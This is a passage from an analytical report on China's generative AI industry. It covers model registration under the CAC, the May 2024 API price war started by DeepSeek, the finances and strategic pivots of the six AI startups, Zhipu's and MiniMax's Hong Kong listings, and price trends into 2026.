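The CAC accepted 133 filings in September and October 2026, more than it did in the system's first seven months. Beijing had about 30% of the national total in January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

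The CAC's total of 1,245 counts services, not separately trained base models, and one company can file several. TC260-003 allowed a provider to build its service on another company's filed model. A provider that adapts such a model may well need its own filing, since registration is for services that call a filed model directly. According to MERICS, many Chinese models also build on open ones, especially Meta's Llama. The list excludes models that are not offered to the mainland public. It better indicates how many AI products companies want to sell in China than how many companies can afford pre-training, and it is not a continuation of the press and broker counts from 2023.

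### Did the rules hold companies back?

MERICS blames "heavy state-imposed regulatory requirements" for China's late start in competing with ChatGPT. Colville says almost the opposite, that loose oversight let a great many companies enter.

Colville is right about entry, because nobody needed the CAC's permission to train a model, announce it or try it out with business customers. That is why there were already so many models before the CAC had approved any chatbot under the new rules. The April draft would have covered research and development, but it never took effect. Colville also reports that registered generative algorithms increased twelvefold in the year to June 2024. That figure appears to come from the older algorithm registry, so it reflects how many companies were launching products and is weak evidence of how easily they passed the model tests.

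MERICS makes the stronger argument about public release. Baidu had shown Ernie Bot by mid-March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. Regulation probably delayed the release by five and a half months at most, since Baidu would have spent some of that time improving the product anyway. The delay does not explain why Chinese companies had nothing comparable when ChatGPT appeared, because the rules then in force did not stop them from training a similar model.

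The wait for approval may have helped the startups. Baidu had a chatbot months before most of them but could not build a mass audience over the spring and summer, and Zhipu, Baichuan and MiniMax then opened on the same day as Baidu. But employing monitoring staff and constantly updating question banks is a heavier burden for a company of a hundred people than for Baidu.

The regulator also enforces the rules after launch. The law firm Merits & Tree (2026) reports that it dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign. That is several times the number of filed and registered services, so many small products may never have gone through filing or registration, although the total could include other kinds of violation.

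### Approval and fundraising

Government approval may have helped startups raise money. Zhipu announced its 2023 fundraising less than two months after its approval, and Baichuan's October round and Alibaba's investment in Moonshot also came after approval. However, Meituan had signed its agreement with Zhipu before the final rules existed.

The other cases suggest that approval had little effect on valuations. 01.AI became a unicorn two months before its approval. MiniMax's valuation, before counting the new money, rose by about 19% between its July 2023 round and its next one, a modest gain for a period that included both its approval and a boom in AI investment. Investors presumably expected well-connected companies with competent engineers to be approved. Failing would have been a serious problem for a startup, since it could not have offered a chatbot to the public in China. But five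 of the six had approval by the end of January 2024, so approval gave investors little help in choosing between them.

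## The price war of May 2024 and what became of the six startups

Most of the chatbots that the CAC approved were free for consumers, so developers hoped to earn money by selling businesses API access to the underlying models. The price of that access collapsed in May 2024. DeepSeek started the price war on 6 May by offering a new model, DeepSeek-V2, for 1 yuan per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and 2 yuan per million output tokens (the text the model writes back). Baidu was then charging 120 yuan per million output tokens for its best model, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China as Alibaba Cloud enters the fray*. By 22 May, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent had all cut prices or launched very cheap models.

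### What got cheaper

| Date in May 2024 | Company and model | Old price (yuan per million tokens) | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | DeepSeek-V2 | New model | Input 1, output 2 |
| 11 or 13 | Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | 5 | 1 |
| 15 | ByteDance Doubao Pro | New to the market | Input 0.8 |
| 21 | Alibaba Qwen-Long | Input 20, output 20 | Input 0.5, output 2 |
| 21 | Baidu Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | Not reported | Free |
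| 22 | iFlytek Spark Lite | Not reported | Free |
| 22 | Tencent Hunyuan-lite | 8 | Free |
| 22 | Tencent Hunyuan-standard | Input 10, output 10 | Input 4.5, output 5 |

Alibaba's prices and those for Hunyuan-standard are from *大模型为何纷纷降价* (roughly, "Why large models are all cutting prices"; Wu and Cui, 2024), and the old price of Hunyuan-lite is from the brokerage Futu. Press reports from the week of the cuts mostly agree, but *Baidu Follows Alibaba's Steep LLM Price Cut* (Chen and Zheng, 2024) dates Zhipu's cut two days later than KrASIA does. *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* (Zheng, 2024) puts the cut in Hunyuan-standard's input price at almost 88%, compared with 55% in Wu and Cui. *Tencent is latest Chinese tech giant to enter LLM price war* (Deng) gives a range of 50% to 87.5%, so Tencent probably sold more than one standard version.

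ByteDance said that Doubao Pro cost 99.3% less than the industry average. It was comparing its price with one of 120 yuan per million tokens, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Released DouBao Large Model*. Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Cloud triggers a fierce battle* (2024) identifies this as Alibaba's price for one of its top models. DeepSeek and Zhipu were already charging 1 yuan, so ByteDance undercut its cheapest competitors by only a fifth. Its price also covered only input. Both Caixin's *ByteDance Enters AI Arena with Doubao, Offering Ultra-Low Cost and Versatile Applications* (2024) and South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance launches low-cost Doubao AI models for enterprises* (2024) give it as the cost of a 1,000-token prompt.

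Alibaba's claim that one yuan would buy two million Qwen-Long tokens was true only of input. A company using the model to summarise customer complaints might send it 100 million tokens a month and get back 10 million. Before Alibaba's price cut, it would have paid 20 yuan per million tokens for both input and output, or 2,200 yuan. After the cut, it would have paid 50 yuan for input and 20 for output, a total of 70 yuan, or 97% less. Another company might send 10 million tokens of instructions and get back 100 million tokens of advertising copy. It would also have paid 2,200 yuan before the cut, but 205 yuan after it, almost three times as much as the first company.

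The cuts left out many of the more capable models. Wang and Wang (2024), in *人工智能大模型"价格战"的原因及影响分析* (roughly, "Causes and effects of the large-model price war"), note that the free models were mostly small ones and that Zhipu kept GLM-4 at 100 yuan per million tokens, a hundred times its new entry-level price. iFlytek's best model cost 21 yuan per million input tokens, according to *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024). Tencent cut the input price of Hunyuan-pro by 70% but not the output price. Wang and Wang, who work at the government think tank CCID, add that companies did not cut what they charged for adapting a model to a customer's data or for deploying it. Customers on Baidu's platform could use some models for free but still paid for those services.

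### Why prices fell

DeepSeek could charge so little because V2 needed less hardware for each token. A language model writes one token at a time and keeps intermediate results for all the text so far, which takes up a lot of expensive memory. V2 compresses these results to 5% to 13% of their usual size, so one chip can serve more customers at once. V2 also divides much of its network into "experts" and runs only a few of them for each token, so most of its 236 billion parameters are idle at any moment. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the price was slightly above cost. KrASIA estimated a much larger gross margin, above 70%, but assumed that the servers were fully busy.

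The companies that followed DeepSeek did not have its design. Zhang Junlin, a head of research at the social network Sina Weibo, told Zheng that the models had become so similar that when one internet company cut prices, the others had to follow.

The internet companies also sold cloud services. A business that builds a product on Alibaba's model is likely to rent Alibaba's servers and storage too, which is why KrASIA describes the models as a "storefront" for those services. Alibaba badly wanted such customers. Its cloud revenue had grown by only 3% in the latest quarter, as Wallstreetcn reported, and it had told investors to expect a return to double-digit growth.

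Liang believed that the large companies were selling at a loss, since their costs were much higher than his. Tan Dai, the head of ByteDance's cloud division, said that better technology, not just a subsidy, had made the low price possible. Both men had products to sell, and the companies did not publish their costs. But Alibaba cut Qwen-Long's input price to one-fortieth in a day, and its costs cannot have fallen that fast. Either it had been making an enormous margin, or it was now accepting a very thin one, possibly a loss, to win cloud customers.

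### How the startups answered

Zhipu had cut its price before ByteDance did, but Liang pointed out that the cut applied only to an entry-level model. Zhipu also gave new customers 25 million free tokens. Most startups did not follow, according to Wu and Cui. 01.AI openly refused, with Kai-Fu Lee saying on 21 May that price wars hurt everyone involved. He kept the new Yi-Large model at 20 yuan per million tokens, forty times Qwen-Long's new input price. By October 01.AI had a cheaper model, Yi-Lightning, and Lee told TMTPost (2024) that the company did not lose money on it. Moonshot, meanwhile, was trying out tips from users.

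Several of the founders spoke about the price war at a Beijing conference in mid-June. *CEOs of China's AI startups hail rapid development in domestic market* (Global Times, 2024) quotes Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, as saying that new technology had lowered his company's costs and that this was "not just a simple price war". He also expected very cheap models to become infrastructure, like water and electricity, which would give model companies more room to grow. Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan said that many companies had trained their own models for fear of falling behind, and that low prices would persuade them to become customers again (Cheng, 2024, *LLM price war sees cream rise to top*). Yang Zhilin of Moonshot said his company would not join price wars blindly. He thought businesses could avoid them once AI did more of the work than people, and estimated that it then did perhaps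 1%.

Any of the three would have found it hard to say publicly that the price war could ruin his company, since future investors might be listening. Fu Sheng, the chief executive of the app developer Cheetah Mobile, said more bluntly that the large companies were using models to win cloud customers, and that startups without a cloud business would have to find another way to make money.

### More customers or less revenue

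Tan argued that low prices would bring in customers, because a business could afford a failed experiment if it cost 8,000 yuan instead of 800,000. Wang and Wang worried more about the startups, which might run out of cash if they matched the cuts or lose customers if they did not. In *中国大语言模型启动价格战，推动人工智能加速上云* (August 2024), Gartner expected very little short-term effect on businesses, partly because most were still at an early stage of using the technology.

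Zhipu and MiniMax later published accounts that allow a partial test. Zhipu's are in the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its registered English name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, and MiniMax's are in its *Annual Report 2025*. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, such as computing power.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
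|---|---|---|
| **Zhipu (million yuan)** | | |
| Revenue | 312 | 724 |
| Revenue from cloud services, mainly the API | 48 | 190 |
| Gross margin on cloud services | 3.3% | 18.9% |
| Gross margin on models installed at customers' sites | 66.0% | 48.8% |
| Research and development | 2,195 | 3,180 |
| Adjusted loss | 2,466 | 3,182 |
| **MiniMax (million dollars)** | | |
| Revenue | 30.5 | 79.0 |
| Gross margin | 12.2% | 25.4% |
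| Research and development | 189.0 | 252.8 |
| Adjusted loss | 244.2 | 250.9 |

Zhipu's margins for 2024 support the pessimists. It made almost nothing on its cloud services, which competed with Alibaba's and ByteDance's, but earned a very good margin on installing models on customers' own computers. The price war explains little of Zhipu's overall loss, however, since the company spent seven times its revenue on research and development. If it had charged ten times as much for cloud services in 2024 without losing any customers, it would have earned about 436 million yuan more and still lost about 2 billion.

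MiniMax was less exposed. In 2024 about 71% of its revenue came from consumer products such as Talkie, and 70% came from outside mainland China. Its revenue grew almost ninefold that year and its gross margin went from negative to positive. Its losses also came mostly from research. (The unadjusted loss for 2025, $1.87 billion, is much larger because the company's rising value increased what it owed on paper to holders of its preferred shares.)

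The evidence that low prices lead to wider use is weaker than Tan's argument suggests. Zhipu's cloud revenue nearly quadrupled in 2025, but the company attributes that growth to better models, and its higher margin partly to price increases. Cheap access may have persuaded businesses to try the technology, but by 2025 at least some were willing to pay more for better models.

### DeepSeek overtakes the six

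DeepSeek caused the startups more trouble in the winter of 2024–25 than it had in May. In December it released V3, which it said cost $5.6 million to train (Fortune, 2026), and in January it released R1, a model for step-by-step reasoning. Anyone could download and run both, so the startups had to compete with strong free models as well as cheap APIs. They also had to explain to investors why they needed so much money to build something similar. Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) reports that Zhipu's workforce shrank from about 1,000 to about 800 by mid-2025 and links the company's difficulties that year to DeepSeek.

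Two of the six stopped trying to build the largest general models. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI said in October 2024 that any of the six with enough talent and determination could get the money and chips for pre-training. But he later said in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot* that only the technology giants could afford super-large models, and that 01.AI would train nothing bigger than Yi-Lightning. The company set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba Cloud, its investor, to train very large models whose output could help train smaller ones. 01.AI has since concentrated on applications for particular industries.

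Baichuan chose medicine. Bae (2026), in *'6대 신흥기업' AI LLM 지형도 재편* (roughly, "The six startups redraw the AI map"), quotes Hu Yanping, a professor in Shanghai, as saying that both companies have given up general foundation models for industry-specific ones. DeepSeek probably sped up these decisions, but Lee objected to the cost of training, which had been a problem for years.

Liang predicted in July 2024 that two or three of the six startups would survive and that others might become something else. He was a little too pessimistic, since four of them (Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun) were still building large general models in June 2026.

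### Listings and a very large share sale

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax the next day. Zhipu had first prepared to list in Shanghai, but switched to Hong Kong after hearing nothing from the mainland securities regulator. It offered shares at HK$116.20 each and raised HK$4.9 billion after costs, including the proceeds from extra shares it sold in February. It had spent over 93% of that by the end of June.

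On 9 July Zhipu agreed to sell up to 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, almost fourteen times the listing price. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) shows that this was 13% below the previous day's closing price. The law firm Linklaters (2026), which advised Zhipu, says the sale raised about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion). That is over three times what Zhipu raised in all its private rounds, in exchange for only 4.25% of the company. The price valued Zhipu at about $94 billion, or roughly 900 times its 2025 revenue, so investors were paying almost entirely for future growth.

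Zhipu plans to spend the new money by the end of 2027. Like MiniMax, it is preparing a second listing, in Shanghai. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) concludes that Chinese AI companies lag far behind American ones in revenue and profitability, and probably need the stock market to keep expanding. Zhipu, for example, spent its listing money in under six months, and could do so safely only because investors were eager to buy more shares.

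Moonshot has stayed private. On 31 December 2025 Yang told staff that AI startups could still raise money more efficiently in private markets, and the company then had over 10 billion yuan in cash. Its open model Kimi K3 was climbing the global rankings by August 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026). StepFun reportedly raised about $2.5 billion in May 2026. In June it was preparing to list in Hong Kong, and it could become the third of the six startups to do so.

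### Prices since 2024

Prices kept falling for a while. Alibaba made a second round of cuts in September 2024 and then a third, which lowered the price of a model that handles images by 85%, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech giants continue to slash prices of LLMs*. Prices began to rise in early 2026, when customers started using far more tokens to run agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. Zhipu says demand has exceeded the available computing power since February. It raised the price of its subscription for programmers by 30% that month, and by March its API prices were 83% higher than at the end of 2025. The company that had called cheap models infrastructure now described the market as moving on from a "blind price war". Other Chinese developers also raised prices, and some stopped selling unlimited use, according to Fortune.

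DeepSeek did not join them. In April 2026 its V4-Flash model cost $0.28 per million output tokens, or about 2 yuan, almost exactly what V2 had cost two years earlier. Moonshot's Kimi cost $4, or roughly 27 yuan. That was more than the price Lee had refused to cut in 2024, but for a much better model. The increases seem to apply mainly to newer models, since TypingMind's *Qwen Long* still lists that model at about its May 2024 price.

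American companies have also started cutting prices. OpenAI cut the price of one of its cheaper models by 80% in the summer of 2026, as customers from Silicon Valley to Europe turned to Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). That will make it harder for Zhipu and Moonshot to keep raising their own prices, especially abroad.
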